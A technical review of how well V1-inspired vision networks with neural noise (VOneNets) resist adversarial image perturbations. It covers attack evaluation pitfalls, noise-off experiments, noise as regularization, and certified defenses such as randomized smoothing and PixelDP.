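The V1 network scores 27.6% under AutoAttack, the strangest result in the table. Su and Kempe included AutoAttack, which is supposed to be the stronger test, to check that the robustness was genuine. Taken at face value, this result would put the V1 network ahead of adversarial training (26.2%), but the V1 network is far behind under PGD.

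AutoAttack combines several attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands all of them. It normally finds more errors than the attacks chosen by a defense's designers. The paper that introduced it, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), lists eight leading adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack gave seven of them a lower accuracy than their original papers had reported, by up to 4.6 percentage points.

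Su and Kempe's four networks without noise all follow this pattern, with AutoAttack leaving less accuracy than PGD, but in all 14 of their networks with noise AutoAttack left more. So the anomaly comes from the noise, or from the way AutoAttack handles it, and has little to do with V1.

The gap more plausibly comes from how the "rand" version chooses its steps than from too little averaging. By default, it averages 20 samples per step, twice as many as the PGD attack used, and takes 100 steps instead of 20. Its main component, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps, halves them when the loss stops rising fast enough, and then returns to the image with the highest loss so far. In a noisy network, the measured loss varies from draw to draw, so the highest value may come from a lucky draw rather than a better image. Later images then seem to make no progress, so the attack shrinks its steps too early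 and keeps going back to a mediocre starting point. Su and Kempe do not discuss the gap, and this explanation is untested.

Whatever the cause, the table contains direct evidence that AutoAttack failed here. One-step FGSM left the V1 network with 18.1% accuracy, well below the 27.6% left by AutoAttack. With random filters, FGSM left 5.8% and AutoAttack 11.3%. A one-step attack outperforming a stronger one is among the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

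The 9.5% under PGD is therefore a better upper bound on the V1 network's robustness than the 27.6%, which should be disregarded. Counting an image as correct only if the network withstood both attacks would be better still, and could give a figure below 9.5%.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports a similar failure without neural noise. Classifiers with an extra trainable front end kept high accuracy under AutoAttack, but their accuracy fell to between 0% and 3% under a version of PGD adapted to the front end. A standard attack package therefore can't replace an attack adapted to the network when the architecture is unusual.

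### Random filters with the same noise

The control with random filters tests whether noise is enough for robustness. Under PGD, the network kept 0.07% accuracy with noise and 2.4% without it, and Su and Kempe conclude that noise alone is not enough. The filters it is combined with do not have to be V1 filters, though, since their wavelet network with noise kept up to 24.8% under PGD.

In 2020, Dapello and colleagues ran a related experiment on ImageNet. They kept ResNet50's learned first block, rescaled its responses to match V1 firing rates, and added V1-like noise to its output. This improved robustness, but accounted for less than half of VOneResNet50's total gain on attacks and corrupted images combined. They described the filters and the noise as working together, since each helped more when the other was present.

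The results differ partly because of the perturbation budget. A modest benefit at 1/255 could easily vanish at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 control may also have tested weaker noise. Adding noise lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points with the V1 filters but only 0.4 with the random filters. If the random filters produce larger responses than the V1 filters, the same Poisson-like noise disturbs them proportionally less. In that case, the control would show only that weak noise is not enough by itself. Dapello and colleagues avoided this problem in their ImageNet control by rescaling the responses first.

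### Limits of the small-network test

Su and Kempe's experiment is the most direct test of the V1 model at a standard budget, but it changed several things besides the budget. Some of these changes may make the V1 model look worse than it is, and others better.

The CIFAR-10 network after the VOneBlock was very small, with two convolutional layers and a final classification layer. Its adversarially trained counterpart kept 26.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the eight networks in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* kept between 47.4% and 59.5% at the same budget. So 31.5% under PGD is a weak benchmark for adversarial training, and the V1 model scored even lower. But a larger network might have learned to use the noisy responses better. VOneResNet50 had most of a ResNet50 after its VOneBlock.

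The V1 model is also poorly suited to CIFAR-10 images. The standard VOneBlock uses filters 25 pixels wide, which work well for 224-by-224 images. If Su and Kempe kept this size, each filter covered most of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image.

The number of noisy units may also matter. Su and Kempe computed 512 responses at each of the 32 by 32 positions, or about 170 for every value in the input image. The ImageNet version has about 11. With more responses per input value, later layers can average out more of the independent noise, so the effective noise could be much lower in Su and Kempe's small network. Results from Dapello and colleagues in 2020 suggest that the number of units affects robustness. They varied the number of VOneBlock filters from 64 to 1,024 and found the highest white-box accuracy with 64 and 128, while clean accuracy rose with more filters.

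The attack used only ten samples per step, one step size and 20 steps. These settings are modest for a network with this much noise, so a more thorough attack would probably have found more errors. The limited settings matter less for the adversarially trained network because its gradients have no noise, although more steps or restarts could lower its score slightly too.

### Tests on larger pictures since 2022

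Dapello and colleagues published their weights and code in 2020 and invited others to attack the network, but few seem to have done so in depth. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) compared four publicly available models with biological features, including VOneNet, which it describes as robust to small amounts of adversarial noise.

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) gives a more useful comparison. Shah and Raj tested their own defense, which blurs the edges of a picture the way peripheral vision does, against a network they trained with a VOneBlock. The networks were based on an 18-layer relative of ResNet50 and were tested on ImageNet and on Ecoset, a collection of photographs in 565 everyday categories. The attack was Auto-PGD with 25 steps, using per-pixel budgets of 0.002, 0.004 and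 0.008 (about 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255) and L2 budgets from 0.5 to 2. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures and average accuracy under attack.

| Network | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Ecoset, clean | Ecoset, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.3% | 0.1% | 71.2% | 0.8% |
| With VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 72.0% | 16.1% |
| Adversarial training at 0.008 | 61.3% | 43.5% | 61.1% | 47.5% |

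These budgets and the results both lie between those of the two earlier studies. The VOneBlock adds 12 to 15 points over an undefended network, but adversarial training keeps three to four times as much accuracy as the VOneBlock does. The two defenses nearly tied in 2020 but no longer do, although the largest per-pixel budget is only about twice what it was then.

The VOneBlock's figures here may also be too high. Auto-PGD is the main component of AutoAttack, which performed badly against the noise in Su and Kempe's networks. Its 25 steps would also give noisy gradients little chance to average out unless each step used many samples. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks have no such noise, so an attack that handled the randomness better would widen the gap between the VOneBlock and adversarial training.

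More recent work on the V1 model has moved away from attacks. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), Piper, Oliveira and Marques (one of the two lead authors of the 2020 paper) placed a model of the retina in front of the VOneBlock. They switched off the VOneBlock's noise, tested only ordinary image damage on a reduced version of ImageNet, and left noise at the different stages of vision for future work. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no new attack on a VOneNet, though one may exist.

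The most informative next experiments would be a transfer attack and a repeat of the search over step sizes and gradient samples at 4/255 and 8/255 on a full-sized network. For the transfer attack, the VOneBlock's noise generator can be turned off without changing any weights, so an attacker could compute gradients on a noise-free copy and test the resulting images on the noisy network. Neither Dapello and colleagues nor Su and Kempe report this test. It would take 10 to 128 times less computation than averaging, and if it lowered accuracy more than the averaged attack does, the published accuracies would be too high.

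## What noise does during training

Under the averaged attacks, VOneResNet50 stayed about 25 points ahead of ResNet50 at ε = 1/255, but a stronger attack could still shrink that lead. As a more direct test, Dapello and colleagues also trained VOneResNet50 with noise as usual, then turned the noise off both while the attack computed its gradients and while the network classified the resulting images.

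With the noise off, the network gives the same output and gradient on every pass over the same input, so an attacker doesn't need to average gradients, and no noise can mask a small perturbation. If noisy gradients fully explained the network's robustness, its accuracy under attack would drop to that of a network trained without noise. Any advantage that remains must come from the weights.

### VOneResNet50 with the noise switched off

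It did not drop that far. The table gives average accuracy over the same six weak attacks as before. The last figure is 51.1% minus the published drop of 30.6 points, and the middle one follows from the statement that more than half of the gain over ResNet50 remained.

| Network | Noise in training | Noise in attack and test | White-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | No | 16.4% |
| VOneResNet50 | Yes | Yes | 51.1% |
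| VOneResNet50 | Yes | No | More than about 34% |
| VOneResNet50 | No | No | 20.5% |

The V1 filters and cell types add only about 4 points by themselves. Training with noise adds at least 13 more, and keeping the noise on during the attack and test adds at most 17. At 1/255, the V1 model's robustness depends entirely on the noise. VOneResNet50 kept 30% accuracy with noise in both training and test, but only about 1%, the same as ResNet50, without noise in training or test.

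No other part of the VOneBlock matters nearly as much as the noise for these attacks. Dapello and colleagues retrained the network five more times, each time removing or altering one other feature, such as the complex cells or the filters for fine stripes. The largest loss was 4.5 points, when they replaced the complex cells with simple ones. Removing the noise raised accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as blur and fog by 1.5 points, so the noise's benefit is specific to adversarial attacks.

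The noise's contribution to robustness also depends on the layers before it. That contribution, measured on adversarial attacks and corrupted images together, more than doubled when the V1 model replaced ResNet50's learned first block.

### A speech network with noise only in training

In 2021, Dapello and colleagues repeated the noise-off test on their speech network, StochCochResNet50, which adds noise after its model of the cochlea. Its task is to identify the word in the middle of each clip from 793 possibilities. During training, they mixed the speech with background sounds at levels from 10 decibels below the speech to 10 above it.

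The experiments compared the network with noise to the same network without noise and to an adversarially trained one. The attacks altered the sound wave itself. Under the main budget, the attacker could change each sample of the wave by up to 0.001, when the typical size of the signal was 0.1, so the perturbation was at least 40 decibels quieter than the clip. Each attack took 32 PGD steps and, when the network had noise switched on, averaged 8 gradient samples per step.

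Adding noise only during training made the network clearly more robust, and keeping it on afterward helped further. With the noise on, accuracy was only slightly below that of adversarial training, which took about 114 hours compared with 18 for the noisy network. Each test set had only 100 clips, so a single score can have a standard error of up to 5 points. Using five sets makes the ordering more trustworthy than any one score, but a slight difference is still hard to judge.

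The checks on the attack were reasonable. Dapello and colleagues varied the number of steps and the step size for each network and reported the lowest accuracy they found. Using more than eight gradient samples did not make the attack on the noisy network more effective. The noise-off result doesn't depend on that finding, because without noise there is nothing to sample. The ordering was the same when the limit was on the total size of the change (L2) instead of the change to each sample of the input, except that adversarial training was more clearly ahead.

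For each of 100 clips, they also made 50 slightly perturbed versions and recorded the networks' responses at every layer. The 50 responses form a cloud, and a measure called manifold capacity estimates how easily a linear classifier could separate the clouds of different clips, which is easier when the clouds are compact. The network trained with noise but run without it had clouds much like those of the adversarially trained network. This is evidence that both kinds of training make later layers respond similarly to a clip and its perturbed copies. Because the perturbations came from a single gradient step at a random starting point, the comparison does not depend on having found the worst perturbation.

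### Noise as a penalty on curvature

A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Dapello and colleagues objected that it did not explain what caused the improvement. An older result about training with noise provides most of the explanation.

Let $h_i$ be the response of unit $i$ at the layer that receives the noise, and let $\xi_i$ be the noise in that unit, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_i^2$. For small noise, the loss is approximately

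$$L(h+\xi) \approx L(h) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i \partial h_j}$$

Training sees many draws of the noise, so it effectively minimizes the average. The first sum averages to zero because the noise does. In the second sum, the terms that pair two different units also average to zero, because the draws are independent. What remains is

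$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[L(h+\xi)\right] \approx L(h) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i^2}$$

The second derivative measures how sharply the loss curves upward when unit $i$ changes. Noise raises the loss more at the bottom of a narrow valley than at the bottom of a wide one, so training with noise acts like ordinary training with a penalty on curvature. The penalty is heaviest where the noise is largest. In the VOneBlock, the variance is $(az+b)/a^2$, which is about 0.6 for a silent unit, 3.4 for a response of 1 and 29 for a response of 10. Curvature is therefore penalized about 50 times as heavily in a unit with a response of 10 as in a silent one.

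Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, gave the classic argument that adding noise to a network's inputs during training acts as a penalty on the loss. He expanded the error for small noise and found an extra term that included second derivatives of the network's outputs, which can be negative. He showed that the second-derivative part vanishes, to the order of the approximation, at the weights that minimize the total error. Only the squared slopes of the outputs remain, so the noise discourages outputs that change quickly with the input. In principle, a designer could add this penalty to the loss instead of using noise and get the same network. This explains how the benefit of noise can survive when the noise is off.

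*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to noise inside the network. With the usual classification loss, the main part of the penalty can never be negative. In small networks with noise in every layer, it was larger than all the other terms combined, both before training and during the first 100 steps. Networks trained with the penalty instead of the noise followed nearly the same course as networks trained with the noise. The paper also found that the penalty produces larger margins between the correct class and its rivals.

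### From a flatter loss to resisting an attack

Flattening the loss against random disturbances does not automatically protect a network against chosen ones. The connection is easiest to see with two classes. Let $M$ be the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, and let $m_i$ be the rate at which $M$ changes with unit $i$. If $M$ is roughly linear in the responses, the penalty becomes

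$$\frac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,s^2, \qquad s^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 m_i^2$$

where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class and $s$ is the standard deviation that the noise produces in the margin.

Now suppose an attack shifts each unit's response by $d_i$. The margin changes by $\sum_i m_i d_i$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of that change:

$$\left|\sum_i m_i d_i\right| \le s\,\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{d_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

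The square root is the total size of the shift, with each unit's shift measured in standard deviations of that unit's noise. The attack cannot change the answer unless this total exceeds $M/s$, so training that raises $M/s$ gives real protection. This protection remains when the noise is turned off, because the inequality contains no random draw.

This guarantee is weak. A network with $M = 3s$ answers correctly on 99.9% of noise draws, but the VOneBlock has 1.6 million units, and shifts of just 0.0024 standard deviations in every unit combine to a shift of 3 standard deviations. Whether an attacker can produce a harmful shift of that kind by changing pixels depends on the filters. This calculation suggests that noise gives some protection at very small attack budgets, but that the protection runs out as the budget grows.

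Under the small-noise formula, a network could also shrink the penalty without becoming more robust. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the network could multiply all its scores by a large number. Its margin and $s$ would grow together, leaving $M/s$ unchanged. Training with large noise prevents this because the network gets the answer wrong on some draws, and a confident wrong answer has a very high loss, so the network has to raise $M/s$ itself. The noise in a VOneBlock is often larger than the response, far outside the range where Bishop's approximation is accurate, and this may help the VOneBlock.

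Noise may have done less for ResNet50's learned filters partly because the network could shrink the penalty without becoming flatter with respect to the pixels. With Poisson-like noise, making every response 100 times larger also makes the variance 100 times larger. If the later weights shrink by a factor of 100, the network computes the same function, but the curvature falls by a factor of 10,000 and the penalty by a factor of 100. A VOneNet cannot do this because its filters are fixed. ResNet50 might be able to if the rescaling to V1 firing rates stayed fixed during training, but nobody seems to have checked.

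### Why noisy pictures do not have the same effect

If training with noise flattens the loss, adding noise to the training images should help too. Dapello and colleagues tested a ResNet50 that other researchers had trained on images repainted in different artistic styles and on images with added noise, which came from a generator trained to confuse the network as much as possible. Its accuracy on images with ordinary damage was 52.6%, compared with 38.8% for the standard ResNet50. Under the white-box attacks, its accuracy was 17.3%, compared with 16.4%.

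This network and the noise-off VOneResNet50 were both attacked without noise, so comparing them is a fair test of what each had learned. This network gained 1 point over ResNet50, while VOneResNet50 gained at least 17. Training with noise is evidently not enough by itself, as the digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested.

The inequality above gives a plausible reason. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range is already easy to see. Against noise of that size, an attack that changes all 150,528 values by 1/255 has a total size of about 15 standard deviations, and one that changes them by 1/1020 has a total size of about 4. A network would need a margin 15 times as large as the noise in that margin to be sure of resisting the larger attack. Noise in the VOneBlock can be much larger relative to the signal without making the picture unrecognizable,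 because each part of the picture drives many units and later layers can combine them. However, the two networks also differ in other ways, including the fixed filters, and no experiment has isolated the effect of where the noise is added.

### What the noise-off test leaves open

The test rules out only gradient obfuscation caused by randomness. A network without randomness can still have misleading gradients, as saturated networks do. Noise-trained networks are slightly suspect here because their larger margins make the loss and its gradient smaller around a correctly classified image. However, small gradients don't weaken PGD unless the computer rounds them to zero.

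Dapello and colleagues checked for this by running a second attack, by Brendel and Bethge, on the noise-off VOneResNet50. The attack starts from an image the network already gets wrong and moves toward the original along the boundary between the wrong and correct answers. Because it uses gradients at the boundary, a flat region around the original image does not affect it. Accuracy was nearly the same as under PGD at budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255. This is good evidence that the noise-off network has no hidden weakness near the original image, though the test covered only those two budgets and 500 starting images.

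The average over six attacks also doesn't show how the remaining robustness is distributed among them. An average of 34% could come from 34% on every attack, or from 60% on the three weaker attacks and 8% on the three stronger ones. In the second case, nearly all the benefit of training would be against perturbations so small that rounding to 8 bits would remove them.

At larger budgets, there is little robustness left to explain. VOneResNet50 was already close to chance at ε = 4/255 with its noise on, and it was less robust on average with its noise off. Su and Kempe's main comparison, at 8/255, used noise in both training and testing or in neither, so their 9.5% cannot be divided between the effects of training and test-time noise. The corresponding doubt is smaller for speech, because the noisy network nearly matched an adversarially trained one at the budget used for adversarial training.

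## How noise at test time can hide a small perturbation

Keeping the noise on during the attack and the test raised VOneResNet50's average accuracy by up to 17 points more than training with noise alone. Some of that gain may come from noisy gradients, and a more thorough attack could remove it. The rest may remain however good the attacker's gradients are, because if the noisy responses to an attacked picture fall among the responses to the original, the later layers cannot treat the two differently.

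### How much two noisy responses overlap

Suppose a unit's average response to a picture is 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the average to 1.1. A response of 1.3 could easily come from either version of the picture, so a single response provides almost no evidence about whether an attack took place.

The total variation distance puts a number on this. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For two Gaussian distributions with the same noise, whose averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, it is

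$$D = 2\Phi(d/2) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An observer who sees one draw and has to guess whether the picture was clean or attacked can be right at most $\Phi(d/2)$ of the time. This is 52% at $d = 0.1$ and 69% at $d = 1$.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues proved in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) that an attack can raise the error rate of such a classifier by at most $D$. By definition, the attack changes the probability of any event in the noisy responses by at most $D$. The later layers use only those responses, and no processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the probability of a wrong answer also rises by at most $D$. This bound holds no matter how the attacker finds the perturbation. They added the noise to the input, but the argument also works for noise inside a network if no connection carries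 the clean signal around the noise.

Subtracting $D$ from the accuracy gives a valid limit but a pessimistic one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the exact worst case. If a network classifies a picture correctly on a share $p$ of noise draws, an attack that shifts the responses by $d$ leaves it correct on at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d\right)$$

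of them. The later layers divide all possible noisy responses into those that lead to the right answer and those that lead to a wrong one. The division that loses the most when the responses shift is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and the formula gives the loss for that boundary. The table applies both limits to a network that is right on 90% of draws.

| Shift $d$ | Total variation distance | Accuracy kept, subtracting the distance | Accuracy kept, exact worst case |
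|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 86% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 70% | 78% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 52% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 22% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 3% | 4% |

The last column also applies to average accuracy over a set of pictures, if the attack shifts no picture by more than $d$. The formula curves upward as $p$ increases, so a mixture of easy and hard pictures has an average accuracy at least as high as a set in which every picture has the average $p$.

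### Why small shifts add up

For many units with independent noise, $d$ is the total shift that already appeared in the inequality for noise-trained networks, with $u_i$ as the shift in unit $i$ and $\sigma_i$ as the standard deviation of its noise:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

If an attack shifts each of the VOneBlock's 512 × 56 × 56 units by 0.1% of the standard deviation of its noise, $d$ is about 1.3, and a network that was right on 90% of noise draws is guaranteed to be right on only 51%. If the shift is 1%, $d$ is about 13 and the guarantee falls to almost 0%. For a unit with a response of 1, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.85, these shifts are about 0.002 and 0.02. This calculation would not hold for noise that many units share.

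The noise gives little protection because the later layers of a VOneNet combine many units to recover the picture, which also recovers the perturbation. A VOneBlock with fewer units should therefore hide more of the perturbation, which fits the high white-box accuracy of the versions with 64 and 128 filters. If all units had similar relative shifts, going from 512 filters to 128 would halve $d$.

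A large $d$ means that an ideal observer could detect the perturbation, not that the attack succeeds. To succeed, the attacker needs a shift that also pushes the later layers toward a wrong answer, and training with noise makes those layers less sensitive to many shifts. So beyond a $d$ of about 2 or 3, any robustness a network has must come from its weights.

The formula also gives a minimum value for $d$ from a measured drop in accuracy. VOneResNet50 classified 71.7% of clean pictures correctly. PGD with 10 gradient samples per step reduced this to 61.9% at ε = 1/1020 and 30.3% at 1/255. If the noise had constant variance, the attacks must have shifted at least some pictures by 0.27 and 1.09. For small perturbations, the shift is roughly proportional to ε, so it should be four times as large at 1/255 as at 1/1020, and the two minimum values differ by almost exactly that factor. At 4/255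 the same rule would put $d$ at about 4.4 and the worst-case accuracy at about 0.01%, and the network was close to chance. The match is suggestive, but two budgets are little evidence, and a noise-free network could produce the same pattern if its margins followed a bell curve.

### Measuring the overlap in trained networks

*Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes recognition as separating clouds of responses, like those recorded from the speech network. The size and shape of each cloud depend on the noise and on other sources of variation, such as viewing angle.

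Dapello and colleagues used this picture in 2021 to test whether noise hides perturbations. For each image, they recorded the noisy layer's output many times without an attack, then for many copies perturbed slightly with FGSM. They trained a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, on 80% of the points to tell the two clouds apart. They then measured its error on the other 20%, scaled so that 1 meant guessing and 0 meant perfect separation.

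In the CIFAR-10, ImageNet and speech networks, the clouds overlapped most under the weakest attacks. As the attacks grew stronger, the clouds became easier to separate and accuracy fell. More noise increased the overlap at a given attack strength, but it also drew the clouds of different classes together. In a second analysis of the CIFAR-10 network, based on distances between pairs of points, more noise also increased the overlap.

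The direction of these results fits the overlap account well, but they probably exaggerate the amount of overlap for the ImageNet network. Before training the linear classifier, Dapello and colleagues reduced the responses to 5,000 random combinations of units. This projection keeps on average about 0.3% of the squared shift, while the noise in each remaining direction stays roughly the same size, so $d$ becomes about 18 times smaller. A shift of 13, which an ideal observer would never miss, would shrink to 0.7, and even the best possible classifier would then be right only 64% of the time. The later layers of the network receive all 1.6 million responses, so this loss does not affect them. A linear classifier may also miss differences in the shape or spread of the clouds, and the study leaves more sophisticated measures for future work.

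The same study compared noisy networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training kept the cloud of perturbed copies of a picture at a stable width from layer to layer, so small changes to the pixels remained small in the later layers. In the VOneNets the cloud widened, and the clouds of different pictures were highly entangled at the output of the VOneBlock. Manifold capacity, which is higher when the clouds are easier to separate, has a maximum of 2 in this analysis. For clean pictures it was 0.13 at the output of VOneResNet50's noisy stage and 0.91 in the last layer before classification, so the later layers undo much of the scatter that the noise creates.

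Under weak attacks, a VOneNet's perturbed clouds had about the same capacity as its clean clouds, while an ordinary ResNet50 lost capacity quickly. Part of this difference arises because the two networks start from different baselines. Without noise, ResNet50's repeated responses to a clean picture are identical and form a single point, so its capacity starts at the maximum and any spread counts as a loss. The VOneNet starts with a wide cloud, which a small perturbation hardly widens.

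Dapello and colleagues repeated the analysis with random perturbations instead of adversarial ones and found the same trends. This is a useful control because every network then received identical images. It also means the geometry describes how a network responds to small changes in general, not just harmful ones.

### From overlap to guarantees

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each picture, turns the overlap argument into a proof for individual pictures. The designer trains an ordinary classifier on pictures with the same kind of noise, and the system returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the system's answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 size below

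$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. With two classes this becomes $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the shift at which the worst-case formula above reaches 50%. For $p_A = 0.9$ the radius is 1.28σ. The radius is also the largest that anyone can prove from these probabilities alone, because for any larger perturbation some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

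The system cannot compute $p_A$ exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and accepted a 0.1% risk that a given certificate was wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the system classifies correctly with a proven radius at least as large as the stated one. The last column of the table converts each radius into the per-pixel budget that it fully covers in a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

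| Certified L2 radius | Noise σ, brightness from 0 to 1 | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Per-pixel budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 |

With σ = 0.25, the noise in a whole picture has an L2 size of about 97, nearly 200 times the certified radius of 0.5. Most of that noise points in directions unrelated to the perturbation. Only the part along the perturbation's direction helps hide it, and that part has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels the picture has.

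Randomized smoothing's guarantees are still in the same range as the VOneNet's measured robustness. The best attack by Dapello and colleagues reduced VOneResNet50's accuracy to 26% at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Randomized smoothing guarantees 19% accuracy at a slightly larger budget, and no future attack can lower that. The guarantee comes with lower clean accuracy and requires many passes per picture.

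Noise inside the network can provide a certificate too. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, introduced a defense called PixelDP that can place its noise after a network's first layer, as a VOneNet does. Differential privacy is a standard for releasing statistics from a database without exposing any single record, and it requires the output to have nearly the same distribution when one record changes. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomized function $A$ meets the standard if, for any two pictures $x$ and $x'$ within the permitted distance and any set of outputs $S$,

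$$P(A(x) \in S) \le e^{\kappa} P(A(x') \in S) + \tau$$

where κ and τ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. (The usual symbols are ε and δ, which already have other meanings here.)

The designer first finds the sensitivity Δ of the layers before the noise, meaning the largest change in their output per unit of change in the picture. For a linear layer and L2 perturbations, Δ is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. To cover perturbations up to size $L$, the Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of

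$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\tau)}\;\frac{\Delta L}{\kappa}$$

for κ up to 1. All layers after the noise inherit the guarantee as long as none of them has access to the picture by another route. The network's answer is then provably stable if the average score of its top class exceeds $e^{2\kappa}$ times that of the runner-up plus $(1+e^{\kappa})\tau$.

This condition is much stricter than it needs to be. With κ = 1 and τ = 0.05, the noise is about 2.5 times the largest shift the attacker can cause, so $d$ is at most 0.39. In a two-class problem, the top class would need an average score of about 90% to be certified. The exact formula by Cohen and colleagues requires only 65% for the same noise.

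On ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues certified 60% accuracy for L2 perturbations up to 0.1, but clean accuracy fell by 8.5 points. On their 299-by-299-pixel images, that radius covers all perturbations that change each pixel by at most a given amount only when that amount is no more than a twentieth of a brightness step. They also tried to certify per-pixel budgets directly and concluded that a practical defense would need tighter bounds. When they added noise only after training, certified accuracy was close to zero, so a network has to learn to classify noisy responses before the overlap can protect it.

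### What a certificate for a V1-like stage would need

Because the VOneBlock's filters are fixed, a designer could compute their sensitivity once. For PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues had to constrain the weights before the noise throughout training to keep their sensitivity from growing. The rest of the proof should be routine for the VOneNet with constant-variance Gaussian noise that Dapello and colleagues built in 2021, though the certified budget might be very small.

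The original Poisson-like noise is harder to handle because its variance in the VOneBlock depends on the response, so the attacker changes the noise along with the signal. Lecuyer and colleagues met a similar difficulty with a common preprocessing step that rescales each picture by its own statistics. They removed the step because it made the sensitivity depend on the input. In randomized smoothing, the noise level does not change with the picture, but it can differ between directions. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions with such noise that certify regions of other shapes.

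A change in the amount of noise is itself evidence of an attack. For small shifts, the evidence from the averages and the evidence from the spread combine into

$$d^2 \approx \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2 l_i}\right)$$

where $l_i$ is the expected spike count of unit $i$. The second term in the brackets comes from the spread, and it matters most at low counts. For a unit with a response of 1, the expected count is 0.42 and the spread carries slightly more evidence than the average does. In the earlier example, in which each unit shifts by 0.1% of its noise, $d$ rises from 1.3 to 1.9 if every unit has this response, and the guaranteed accuracy falls from 51% to 28%. At a response of 10 the correction is only about 7% of $d$. The low firing rates that make the VOneBlock so noisy thus also make its noise a worse hiding place than constant-variance noise of the same size.

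In the original design, spontaneous firing keeps units noisy even when they don't respond to the input. Su and Kempe's simplified noise leaves those units noise-free. If an attack makes just one of them respond, even weakly, the clean and attacked distributions no longer overlap, and the argument provides no guarantee.

### Does the classifier have to be random?

Some theoretical work suggests that randomness gives the defender an advantage. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modeled the problem as a game where a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker chooses perturbations. The attacker incurs a small penalty for each picture it changes or for the size of the changes. They proved that if neither side uses randomness, the game has no stable outcome, so no deterministic classifier is the best choice against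 every attack. They also proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case.

Suppose one perturbation fools only classifier A and another fools only classifier B. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use always succeeds. If the defender flips a coin to choose the classifier for each picture, the attacker must choose a perturbation without knowing the result and succeeds half the time. Pinot and colleagues note that a network with injected noise is an infinite mixture of this kind, because each noise draw produces a different deterministic network.

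On CIFAR-10, a mixture of two classifiers kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. The 55% may be too high, because PGD with averaged gradients can overstate the robustness of randomized ensembles, as the ARC attack showed.

There is also a limit to what randomness can add. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a noisy two-class network assigns picture $x$ to class 1. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier $h_t$ that answers class 1 whenever $p(x)$ is above $t$. Now take a picture from class 1 and suppose that the attacker can push $p$ down to 0.3 but no lower. The noisy network gets the attacked picture wrong 70% of the time. The deterministic classifiers with thresholds of 0.3 or more also get it wrong, and they make up 70% of all thresholds. The same holds for pictures from the other class, so averaging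 over pictures gives

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\text{noisy network}) = \int_0^1 R_{\text{adv}}(h_t)\,dt$$

where $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the error rate under the best possible attack. An average cannot be lower than every value that goes into it, so at least one threshold gives a deterministic classifier that is as robust as the noisy network or more so.

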